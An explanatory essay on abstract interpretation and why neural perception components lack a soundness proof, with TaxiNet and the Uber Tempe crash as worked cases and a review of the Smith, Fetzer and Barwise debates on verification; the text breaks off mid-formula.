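# Learned Perception as an Abstraction Function Without a Soundness Proof

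## Abstraction functions, soundness proofs and the perception loop

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof, rather than trial runs, to show that a system never does certain bad things. Real systems have far too many possible states to check one at a time, so verifiers build a simpler model of the system and prove their claims about the model. An abstraction function maps the detailed states to the simpler ones. Someone must then prove that this mapping is sound, meaning that whatever holds of the simple states also holds of the detailed ones.

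Some cars, drones and experimental aircraft now carry a component that does a similar job. A neural network takes in a camera image, which may be several hundred thousand numbers, and outputs a short description, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "1.2 m left of the centre line". The rest of the system works from that description. The network learned this mapping from examples, and nobody has proved it sound. We need to know what the classical proof does and what it is based on to see what is missing here and whether anything can replace it.

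### Concrete states and abstract states

The standard theory here is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 and which is usually applied to computer programs. A program's *concrete state* is the whole content of its memory at one moment, including the value of every variable and the point the program has reached. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2015) models a program as a set of such states, a subset in which it may start, and a relation that specifies which states can follow which. A state can have several possible successors, which lets the model represent inputs the program does not control, such as sensor readings.

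Because a program's starting state and inputs can vary, a verifier works with the set of all concrete states that could occur at a given point in the program. This set may be enormous or infinite, so the verifier represents it with an *abstract state*, a short description that covers every state in the set. For a program with one whole-number variable, a convenient description is an interval, which needs only a lower and an upper bound.

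Two functions connect the two levels. The abstraction function α maps a concrete set to its description. For intervals, it takes the smallest and largest members, so α({3, 8}) = [3, 8]. The concretization function γ maps a description back to the set of all concrete states it stands for, so γ([3, 8]) = {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}. Applying α and then γ has added 4, 5, 6 and 7, because the interval doesn't record which values between 3 and 8 were in the original set.

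Both levels also have an order, written ⊑ and read "at least as precise as". For concrete sets it is inclusion, and for intervals it means that one lies inside the other. The functions α and γ form a *Galois connection* if, for every concrete c and every abstract a,

α(c) ⊑ a exactly when c ⊑ γ(a).

The right-hand side means that a is a true description of c, since a covers every state in c. The left-hand side means that a is at least as loose as α(c). So the true descriptions of c are α(c) and everything looser. For {3, 8}, the interval [0, 10] meets both conditions, while [4, 10] meets neither because it leaves out 3.

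Substituting α(c) for a makes the left-hand side trivially true, so c ⊑ γ(α(c)), which means that abstraction never loses a state. α(c) is also the best description available, because any other description that covers c is looser. In a lecture course, *Abstract Interpretation*, Rival (2025) proves that at most one α fits a given γ, so defining what each abstract state stands for also determines the best abstraction.

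### One step of a program, worked twice

If the program adds 2 to its variable, the concrete states {3, 8} become {5, 10}. The analyst needs a matching step on intervals, and the obvious one adds 2 to both bounds, which takes [3, 8] to [5, 10]. That interval stands for {5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10}, which contains both 5 and 10, so the abstract result covers every concrete result.

One example proves nothing about other sets, of course. The general condition for an abstract step F♯ to stand in soundly for a concrete step F is that, for every abstract state a,

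F(γ(a)) ⊑ γ(F♯(a)).

This means that running the real step on any concrete state that a stands for gives an outcome within what the abstract step predicts. For "add 2", the proof is a line of arithmetic. If x lies between l and h, then x + 2 lies between l + 2 and h + 2.

Bertrane and colleagues work the same example with an increment of 1, and they point out that an abstract step that sends every interval to [−∞, +∞] is also sound, though useless. The dangerous mistake is to make the interval too narrow. If the increment is 2 and a programmer mistakenly sends [l, h] to [l + 2, h + 1], then [3, 8] becomes [5, 9] instead of [5, 10], and the result omits the real value 10.

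Induction makes it unnecessary to check each step of a program's run separately. If the first abstract state covers every possible start, and each abstract step covers the concrete step it stands for, then the abstract states cover the concrete ones throughout the run. *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2004) uses the example of a small program that sets x to 0 and then repeatedly adds 1 while x is below 100. The interval [0, 100] contains the starting value, and adding 1 to any value in the interval below 100 gives another value in the interval. These two checks prove that x stays within [0, 100] in every state the loop can reach.

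### False alarms

Suppose the program adds 2 and then divides by x − 7. The concrete values of x are now 5 and 10, so the divisor is −2 or 3, never zero. An interval analyser represents these values only as [5, 10], which includes 7, so it has to raise a false alarm about a possible division by zero.

Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* depicts every possible execution of a program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. Testing follows some of the curves and may miss one that enters the zone. A sound abstraction is a band that contains all the curves, so if the band stays clear of the zone, every curve does too. If the band overlaps the zone, the analysis raises an alarm, which is false when no curve enters the zone.

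False alarms do not make an analyser unsound. Soundness means that wherever the analyser reports no possible error, there is none. It does not require that every reported error can really happen. But an engineer has to look into each false alarm, so an analyser that raises thousands of them is of little help. An analyser that raises few false alarms is called precise, and a finer abstraction can improve precision. If the analyser kept a short list of intervals instead of a single one, it could keep [5, 5] and [10, 10] separate, and the alarm about 7 would go away, but the analysis would need more memory and time.

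No tool can eliminate false alarms on all programs. Most interesting questions about programs are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. An analyser that always stops and never wrongly approves a program must therefore sometimes return an inconclusive result for a correct program. Designers accept this and tune their tools to the programs their users care about.

### What the proof takes as given

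The proof for "add 2" was easy because "add 2" has an exact meaning. Without that meaning, F would not denote anything, so the soundness condition would be impossible to state, rather than false.

The meaning comes from a *formal semantics*, a mathematical model of everything the system can do when it runs. Cousot and Cousot (1992) state explicitly in *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks* that the correctness proof requires one. This requirement is reasonable for programs, because people designed the programming language and can write down what each instruction does to memory.

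The model has to include the program's environment. According to Bertrane and colleagues, an analysis can always soundly allow for more executions and environments than really occur, but it can never soundly omit one, however rare. If the analyst does not know how the processor will round fractional numbers, the analysis has to assume the worst case for every operation that rounds. If the program reads a voltage, the analysis can allow for every value the hardware register can hold. A ten-bit register holds one of 1,024 numbers, so an analysis that covers them all covers every reading that could reach the program, without needing a model of the wire.

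The proof also needs a γ, which defines what each abstract state means in terms of concrete ones, and a formal statement of what counts as an error. The proof is only as good as these inputs, all of which people supply. Bertrane and colleagues concede that it is difficult to design a sound semantics and to describe rigorously every environment in which the software will run. Where engineers treat their model as the specification, they have nothing else to check the model against. Still, engineers have used this approach, through an analyser called Astrée, to verify that the primary flight-control software of commercial aircraft is free of run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow.

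### Soundness without a best abstraction

In a Galois connection, every concrete set has a single best description. Some useful families of descriptions do not provide one. Suppose the analyst describes sets of points in the plane by polygons, which can record relations between two variables that a pair of intervals would lose. Any polygon that contains a disc has a corner outside the disc, and a straight cut can remove the tip of that corner without touching the disc. The result is a tighter polygon that can be cut in the same way, so no polygon is the tightest and α is undefined for the disc.

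In their 1992 paper, Cousot and Cousot address this situation and show how little a soundness proof needs. Their most general version uses only a *soundness relation* σ, without α, γ or an ordering by precision. This relation is a set of pairs ⟨c, a⟩ in which the abstract property a is true of the concrete behaviour c. The proof is a simpler form of the earlier induction. If the concrete and abstract starting points are related by σ, if any related c and a remain related after one concrete step on c and one abstract step on a, and if σ is preserved in the limit for computations that need infinitely many steps, then the final results are also related by σ.

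An intermediate version, between this bare one and the full Galois connection, uses only γ. A description a is sound for c whenever c ⊑ γ(a), whether or not a better description exists. The condition F(γ(a)) ⊑ γ(F♯(a)) does not use α. *A Modular Framework for Stack-Heap and Value Abstractions (Extended Version)* (2026) notes that this form of the condition can prove soundness even where no Galois connection exists.

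Given the abstraction function α, a designer can calculate the abstract steps from the concrete ones, and the results are sound by construction. The relation σ alone provides no such method. Cousot (1996), in *Abstract Interpretation*, describes working from σ alone as the empirical approach, in which someone designs the abstract version by intuition and then proves that it satisfies σ.

That is much closer to the position of an engineer with a trained neural network. The map already exists, produced by training rather than derivation, and the open question is whether its outputs are true of the states they describe. A coarse description of a scene is enough if it is never wrong, so the network doesn't have to give the *best* one. This disposes of one bad objection to treating networks as abstractions, that their outputs are not optimal. But σ relates an abstract object to a concrete one,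 and the concrete one still needs a definition. The 1992 setting therefore keeps the formal semantics, even though it gives up the best abstraction and even the function α.

### The perception loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides a camera-guided vehicle into four parts: the sensor, the perception component, the controller and the dynamics (the physics of how the vehicle moves).

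At any moment the vehicle is in a true state s, for instance its distance from the middle of the lane and the angle at which it points. Engineers call this state the ground truth when an instrument has measured it, a simulator has recorded it or a person has labelled it. The picture also depends on conditions e, such as the light, the weather and the road surface. The camera turns the two together into an image g(s, e). The network h turns the image into an estimate

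ŝ = h(g(s, e)).

The controller, k, chooses an action from the estimate, and the dynamics, f, carry the vehicle to its next state:

s′ = f(s, k(ŝ)).

Then the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) describe the same loop in different notation in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They hold e fixed during a run but acknowledge that real conditions may change.

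In the second equation, the vehicle moves from its true state s, under a command chosen for the network's estimate ŝ. In program analysis, α is usually not computable and serves only as a definition, and an unsound analyser produces a wrong verdict about a program. In the perception loop, by contrast, the abstraction runs on board many times a minute, and a wrong estimate affects the steering.

What would it mean for the network to be sound? Treat the estimate ŝ as an abstract state and ask which true states it stands for. For "pedestrian ahead", γ gives all the situations in which a pedestrian is in the region that counts as ahead. For "1.2 m left of the centre line", γ might give all positions between 1.0 and 1.4 m to the left, if the designers allow 20 cm either way. The network is sound if

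for all s and e in scope, s ∈ γ(h(g(s, e))).

The true state always lies in the set that the network's output represents. "In scope" refers to the states and conditions the designers intend the system to handle, perhaps daylight and dry tarmac.

This condition is the soundness relation applied to one state at a time, and it has the same trade-off with precision. If γ(ŝ) contains only ŝ, the network must be exactly right every time. A larger γ(ŝ) makes the condition easier to meet but gives the controller less precise information about the state. For example, a network that always outputs "somewhere on the road" is sound, but its output is useless for steering.

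Equivalently, the network is sound exactly when, for every image p, γ(h(p)) contains every state in scope that could have produced p under some conditions in scope. If a worn marking looks the same from one metre to the left as from one metre to the right, the output for that image has to cover both positions, and further training cannot remove the ambiguity. Nobody can write down the set of states that could have produced each image because, as Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) observe in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, no formal specification defines which images correspond to which ground truth.

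If the condition did hold, the rest of the safety proof would be familiar. The engineer would show that, from any safe state s, the controller's response to any estimate whose γ contains s leads to another safe state. Given a safe start, induction over the iterations of the loop would then prove that the vehicle always stays safe, just as it proved that x stays inside [0, 100].

### TaxiNet

Researchers' favourite test case for this problem is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway or runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) traces TaxiNet to Assured Autonomy, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. The network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The *cross-track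 error* is how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centre line, in metres. The *heading error* is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line, in degrees. A hand-coded controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

Research groups have studied different versions of the system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 24-layer network that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the network takes 216,000 numbers as input and outputs two.

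The safety requirements also differ. Fremont and colleagues used Boeing's requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues used looser limits, also from their industrial partner. The aircraft must not be more than 8 m from the line, which would put it off the taxiway, or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) spells out the other half of the loop for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine aircraft, taxiing at 5 m/s down a runway at Grant County International Airport. Write p for the cross-track position, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle. In each time step Δt, at speed v, the aircraft moves by

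p ← p + v Δt sin θ and θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ,

where L is the distance between the front and rear wheels. The steering law is φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, with hats because the controller has only the network's estimates. An aircraft that is off to one side therefore gets a command back towards the middle, in proportion to how far off it seems to be. If the aircraft is at p = 1 with no heading error, and the network puts it at p̂ = −1, the command comes out as +0.74 when it should have been −0.74. The aircraft then steers away from the line.

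In the loop, s is the pair of true cross-track and heading errors, and ŝ is the estimated pair. The variable e covers everything else that changes the image, such as the time of day, clouds, rain and tyre marks on the surface. It also includes the aircraft's distance along the runway, which changes what the camera sees without changing s. One pair of true errors therefore corresponds to many images. A soundness condition for TaxiNet requires a choice of γ, which could, for example, map each estimate to all the true pairs within half a metre and two degrees of it. The network would then be sound if the true pair was in that set for every cross-track and heading error in scope, at every hour, in all the weather the designers allow and at every point along the runway.

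## Why the proof has no starting point when a network maps pixels to symbols

A verifier has no starting point for proving TaxiNet's soundness condition, s ∈ γ(h(g(s, e))), because nobody has a definition of g, the camera's part of the loop, or a complete list of what belongs in e. The other terms are easier to specify. A surveyor could measure s on the runway, h is a fixed list of arithmetic operations, and the designers can choose γ.

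### The argument, premise by premise

1. A soundness proof relates a concrete domain to an abstract one, and both need formal definitions.
2. For a perception network, the concrete domain consists of physical scenes and the images they cause.
3. No formal account specifies which images belong to which true state of the scene.
4. So nobody can state the soundness claim as a mathematical proposition, let alone prove it.

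Cousot and Cousot required two formal domains even in the simplest version of their theory, and the requirement also applies outside program analysis. Astorga and colleagues describe the traditional way to prove a controller safe in the physical world. An engineer writes a model of the environment that is simpler than the real environment but allows at least as many behaviours. For example, a model of a car might let it skid by up to some amount without modelling how wet the road is. The engineer then proves the controller safe in the model. By a theorem, the controller is also safe in any environment that the model *simulates*. A model simulates an environment if every starting state of the environment has a counterpart in the model, the model can match every move the environment makes from there, and the two always agree on the quantities the controller reads.

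The environment in this theorem is a mathematical object, with a set of states and a rule for moving between them. Somebody has to judge that an actual road behaves like such an object. Mechanics and track tests give good grounds for that judgement about a car's motion, but the grounds are much weaker for pictures of the road, because optics describes what a lens does with incoming light but not what roads look like.

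Treating images rather than physical scenes as the concrete domain only moves the gap from g to γ. An image is easy to define formally because it is an array of numbers. But γ("1.2 m left of the centre line") must then be the set of arrays that a camera could record from that position, and writing down that set requires already knowing which images belong to which position.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that no such account exists. Astorga and colleagues make this claim about their own systems, a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, and conclude that nobody can prove safety in the real environment. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, give more detailed reasons. Engineers may not know all the conditions that affect the image, the conditions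 may change during a run, and their exact influence on the pixels is unknown. The researchers conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the sensor function. Later work has not filled the gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers in formal methods and robotics, lists languages for specifying perception components and the correctness of a whole vision pipeline among the things the field should still develop.

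In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue that the gap exists because formalising "a stop sign is in view" at the level of pixels would require capturing the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. Anyone who could do that could program a detector directly from the specification, and machine learning would be unnecessary.

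I think this argument is persuasive but proves less than it seems to.

A problem can be easy to specify but hard to solve, as with finding the prime factors of a large number. Similarly, a formal specification might describe how scenes produce images, as in computer graphics, without providing a usable detector. The success of machine learning therefore does not show that a specification is impossible. The weaker premise that nobody has one for real scenes is enough for the argument. A partial specification, for a narrow range of scenes and under stated assumptions, might still support a proof.

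Unlike an open problem in number theory, the soundness of TaxiNet has no exact statement to prove. A better prover would not help until somebody supplied a g.

### Three meanings of "cannot be proved"

People who say nobody can prove a neural network safe may mean different things, and only one of them is the problem here.

They may mean that the network is too large. Mitra and colleagues write that a network can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks. Better tools could ease this serious practical limit. But even if TaxiNet were replaced with a network of twenty neurons, small enough to analyse completely, the soundness condition would still contain g and would be no easier to prove.

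They may mean that the specification is missing, which is the obstacle in the argument above. Smaller networks and faster computers don't remove it.

Or they may mean that verification has limits in principle. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a limit of this kind. He encodes an input, the system's output and a formal policy as a single string x, and writes P(x) if the output satisfies the policy on that input. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. His theorem is that, for any fixed sound proof system whose proofs a computer can list, and for all sufficiently large n, the system contains no proof of any statement of the form

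P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose the system contained such a proof for some huge n. A program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the x in that proof. The program needs only a description of the proof system and the number n, so it is far shorter than n. But it prints x, so K(x) is far smaller than n, which contradicts the proved statement.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, but the theorem only rules out proving compliance and high complexity *together*. The difficulty lies in proving the complexity. If the policy is "the commanded speed is at most 10 m/s", a checker can read the speed from the output and certify every compliant case, however complicated the scene. It can't always certify that the scene is complicated, but the policy doesn't require that. Some policies are undecidable, and no verifier is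 complete for those, but the same limit makes every program analyser return some inconclusive results.

Even if the result were repaired, it would not apply to perception soundness, because Hasan assumes that P is given formally. He recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. For a perception network, that proof would have to connect the label to the actual scene, and nobody can formalise that connection.

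### What network verification proves

Researchers do prove theorems about neural networks, some of them about infinitely many images at once. The most common target is *adversarial robustness*, the property that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. For a chosen image p*, a distance d and a limit ε, the claim is that for every image p,

d(p*, p) ≤ ε implies h(p) = h(p*).

Xie and colleagues describe two main ways to prove a claim about a network. One translates the network and the negation of the claim into a logical formula, then uses a solver to check whether anything satisfies it. If nothing does, the claim holds. Otherwise, the solver can usually produce an image that violates the claim. The other method, abstract interpretation, represents the whole set of images by a simple shape, such as a box, and passes that shape through the network layer by layer.

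A toy network illustrates the second method. It subtracts pixel x₂ from pixel x₁ and outputs "left" if the result is above 0.15. If x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the difference is between 0.2 and 0.5, so the output is "left" for every image with pixels in these ranges.

This is a soundness proof in the Cousots' sense. It can start because the concrete states are arrays of numbers and the network's arithmetic defines the semantics. The proof does not involve the runway, so the theorem is still true if the aircraft is to the right of the line when its camera takes those pictures, even though the network is then wrong about all of them.

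Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, pointed out that pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. In their example, a brightened copy of a handwritten digit was 17.16 away from the original, while a copy with random noise was only 16.02 away. Yet the brightened copy was plainly the same digit, and the noisy one was harder to judge. So they verified that a network gives the same label when an image is shifted, rescaled or brightened within set limits, which is closer to what cameras do. Their method is complete, which means that, given enough computing power, it finds a misclassification of this kind whenever one exists.

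These proofs show only that the label stays the same when the image is altered. We believe the label is correct because a person assigned it to the original image, and the proof extends that judgement to the altered copies only if the alterations do not change what the picture shows. That assumption is safe for digits but not for TaxiNet, where a sideways shift of the centre line in the image is what the camera records when the aircraft moves sideways. A network whose estimate stayed the same under such shifts would be useless for steering.

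Network verification relates a network's inputs to its outputs, but the true state is neither an input nor an output. Mitra and colleagues point out that network verification tools therefore cannot check perception contracts, which limit how far an estimate may be from the true state.

### Two proofs that cost nothing

There are two ways to get a soundness proof without knowing anything about the camera, but each involves a tradeoff.

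One way to give the symbols a meaning is to let "pedestrian" mean whatever the network labels a pedestrian. Formally, let γ(a) be the set of all states in which the network outputs a under at least some conditions in scope. The true state then belongs to the set for the current output by definition, so no experiment could refute the claim that it does. But this definition is useless to a driver, because the set for "road clear" would include every scene in which the network misses a person. A proof that the car never hits anything labelled "pedestrian" would still hold if the car hit someone the network had labelled as something else.

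The definition does show what a real proof would have to establish. It gives the smallest sound γ for the network, so any γ the designers prefer is sound exactly when it contains this one. For TaxiNet, the designers would again need g, this time to show that every position from which the network can output "1.2 m left" lies within their chosen tolerance.

Xie and colleagues propose something close to this redefinition, though more useful. They train a second network to recognise stop signs and verify the claim "if the second network detects a stop sign, the driving network brakes". Both networks are mathematical objects, so a solver can check the claim. The proof establishes a form of agreement between the networks. If snow covers a sign and the second network misses it, the claim places no requirement on the car. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the second network on different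 data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators might supply such networks as references. This makes shared mistakes less likely, but testing is needed to find out by how much.

The other trivial soundness proof is for a network that always outputs "anything", which is even vaguer than "somewhere on the road". The controller must then choose an action that is safe in every possible situation, which for a car probably means staying parked.

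Without some assumption about the camera, a fixed γ cannot exclude any state in scope and still be sound. If soundness must hold for every possible g, it must hold for a broken camera that returns the same picture p in every state. Any state in scope could then have produced p, so γ(h(p)) must contain them all. The same reasoning applies to every other picture. Making the output more informative while keeping it sound requires ruling out some combinations of state and image, which takes knowledge of the world.

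It can still be sensible to begin an analysis by assuming that the network could output anything. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that replaces the camera and network with a map from each true state to all possible estimates. The rest of the system usually fails under this assumption, so the method then works out which sequences of estimates would have kept it safe. These become requirements for the network, but the method doesn't prove that any network meets them.

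### An abstraction that runs

In a 2021 safety argument, Hsieh and colleagues combine an abstraction that exists only in the analysis, like Astrée's intervals, with one that feeds a controller, like TaxiNet's estimates. The network runs on the vehicle and gives one estimate for each image. For the safety proof, the researchers replace the camera and the network with a map M, a classical abstraction used only in the analysis. M takes the true state and conditions and returns a *set* of possible estimates. They then use program analysis to check that the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate in the set the controller receives. The proof applies to the real vehicle only if M's sets contain the estimates the network gives. Hsieh and colleagues do not try to prove that, and offer statistical evidence instead. In simulation, the match was above 90% under some conditions and poor in certain parts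 of the state space.

An error in a running abstraction also affects what happens next. Suppose TaxiNet's position estimate is always 0.5 m too high, while its heading estimate is correct. The steering law sends the aircraft straight ahead when both estimates are zero, so the aircraft settles 0.5 m to one side of the line, and nothing in the estimates reveals the error. With a constant error above 1.5 m, the aircraft would break Boeing's requirement even if the controller worked perfectly.

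Feedback can also help. A vehicle does not move far between two pictures, so a single bad estimate may do little harm if the next one is good. Hsieh and colleagues give this as a reason to study the whole loop, since an analysis of the network alone would count every misclassification as a failure. Errors that persist or recur in the same place are more serious.

False alarms also have different consequences in a moving car. They can cause needless hard braking, which is itself dangerous, so designers have a strong incentive to suppress alarms that might be false.

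### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded. The system planned the car's path from symbols, although these labels came from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, rather than from a network that maps camera pixels to symbols. The record is detailed enough to distinguish several ways in which symbols can fail.

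The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
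| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases because the company worried about false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

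Some of the labels were wrong. The system labelled her a vehicle at times and never labelled her a pedestrian. This violates soundness as defined so far.

The labels were also unstable. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road. A soundness condition that applies to one moment at a time would not rule out this failure. If the label had alternated between "pedestrian" and "other", both true of her, the system would still have dropped her track at every change.

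Finally, the system predicted paths partly from goals, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane, but its vocabulary had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

The system more likely lacked a goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks than the ability to classify them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the stronger claim that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's report can be read that way, because it gives the lack of a crosswalk as the reason the victim was never labelled a pedestrian. But the NTSB's analysis states that the system could identify pedestrians. The report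 adds that the system might predict a mid-block crossing for someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian, which would be impossible if the label were unavailable away from crosswalks.

A gap in the vocabulary isn't always dangerous. An interval analyser can't represent "5 or 10" exactly, so it uses [5, 10], which is less precise but still true. The equivalent for an unknown object would be "something that may move in any direction". But Uber's system assumed that objects labelled "other" were standing still, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. When it gave the pedestrian it hit that label, the label was vague enough to be true, but the system wrongly predicted that she would stay where she was.

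Perception was only part of the cause. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. Uber later ran newer software on the recorded sensor data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The test covered only one known scene, and because Uber had also changed the tracking and braking rules, the result does not show how much the better label contributed.

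The lack of an account of images prevents only a proof that the labels are right. Discarding positions and treating "other" objects as motionless were design rules, and an analyst could have examined them without a model of the sensor. The analyst would assume that measured positions are accurate, let the labels change arbitrarily from one moment to the next, and ask whether the planner always avoids a person walking across the road. Under the rules that the NTSB describes, the planner does not always avoid her.

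## Whether ordinary sensors ever had such a proof

An engineer could answer that none of this is new. Lifts, boilers and autopilots have always relied on sensors, and people ride in lifts without worrying that nobody has proved a theorem about the physical switch in the shaft. If no proof has ever extended to the physical world, it seems unfair to fault a camera and a neural network for lacking one.

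Computer scientists and philosophers argued over the general version of this point in the 1980s and 1990s, when the systems were ordinary programs connected to ordinary instruments.

### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station was picking up radar signals that had bounced off the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen.

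Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the mistake.

Before people write a program that acts on the world, they form a model of the part of the world that matters to it, including some features and ignoring the rest. In one of Smith's examples, the designers of a traffic light assume that vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road. Bicycles contain too little, so cyclists often have trouble with the lights. The designers then use the model's terms to write a specification, which describes what should happen, and a program, which gives the steps for making it happen. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program satisfies the specification. If the model leaves something out, such as the moon, the specification and the program leave it out too,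 and the proof still succeeds.

Two relations therefore matter, one between the program and the model and one between the model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world, and that systems commonly fail because their models are inadequate. He wanted his colleagues to stop using the word "correctness" and call their results "relative consistency". He also warned that simulation doesn't help here, because programmers build simulators from models too.

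The Astrée proofs about flight software have the limit that Smith described. They can cover every value a sensor's register might hold, but they do not show that the value matches the aircraft's speed.

### Fetzer's claim and three replies

The philosopher James Fetzer described a similar gap between an algorithm and a program running on a machine. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that mathematicians can prove things conclusively about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, so people can know how it will behave only with the uncertainty of all empirical knowledge. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he restated the thesis that a formal proof can never guarantee a program's performance absolutely and gives only "relative, inconclusive evidence" about it.

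The article provoked many angry letters. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) accepted much of the premise but not Fetzer's pessimism. He argued that a theorem about a program is about a mathematical model, and applies to the machine to the extent that the model fits it. Usually nobody can prove this fit mathematically, but the same is true of every use of mathematics in science, and engineers still have good reasons to trust many of their models. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it models.

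He thought models of computers were better than most because people build computers and understand them reasonably well. Three of Fetzer's critics, in a letter Barwise quotes, gave the example of a physical AND gate, which does not always behave like the mathematical AND function but differs too little to matter. Fetzer told another critic that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so he and his critics disagreed much less than the letters suggested.

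Peter Ladkin's mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019) refutes in a few lines the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If every possible behaviour satisfies the specification, the proof takes one step and covers the real machine as well as the model. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but it is the same trivial proof that we get for a network that always outputs "anything", and it has as little practical use.

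Ladkin's reply to Smith, *Limiting Program Verification*, offers a more useful idea. If engineers have proved that a program satisfies condition P as long as the hardware works, they can specify the whole system as "P, or the hardware is faulty". If P ever fails, they know the hardware is at fault and that they need a hardware engineer rather than a programmer.

We could write the same kind of statement for a car, "the car stays in its lane, or the perception was wrong". Someone might well prove it, but its value depends on how often the perception is wrong. Engineers have a fair idea of how often circuit boards fail, since they understand hardware failures relatively well, but they mostly don't know how often perception fails. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) note in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that the networks that detect lanes and other cars in their own test vehicle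 come with no specification of their errors.

Ladkin also rejected Smith's remark that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. The statement that a jacket is red is still true if it leaves out the pockets. The Cousots' theory is consistent with his view here, since the interval [5, 10] is a true, though loose, description of the set {5, 10}. Ladkin also argued that if we had access to the world only through models, we could never tell whether a model fitted. We sometimes can tell, so we must sometimes be able to check a description against the world directly. He conceded that there may be no precise way to establish that a missile-warning system's specification matches its users' needs.

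Lawrence Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that E = mc² is also a theorem about a model, and that it has had dramatic effects in the real world. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against people who think that a proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof covering all its functions, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's timing, and whether the functions they specified are the ones they wanted. Paulson adds that, on the evidence so far, people do not find bugs in the verified code itself.

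A proof can remove one source of error almost completely, and the errors that remain are in the assumptions. Barwise expected the worst of these to be in assumptions about a program's surroundings and users. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling those.

### Jackson's lift

Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, showed where such assumptions belong in the argument. The British software engineer, who developed much of this approach with Pamela Zave, separated three descriptions. The requirement R describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. The environment assertion E describes what is true of the world whatever the machine does. The specification S describes how the machine must behave at its boundary, in terms of the signals it can receive and send. The engineer has to show that

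E, S ⊢ R,

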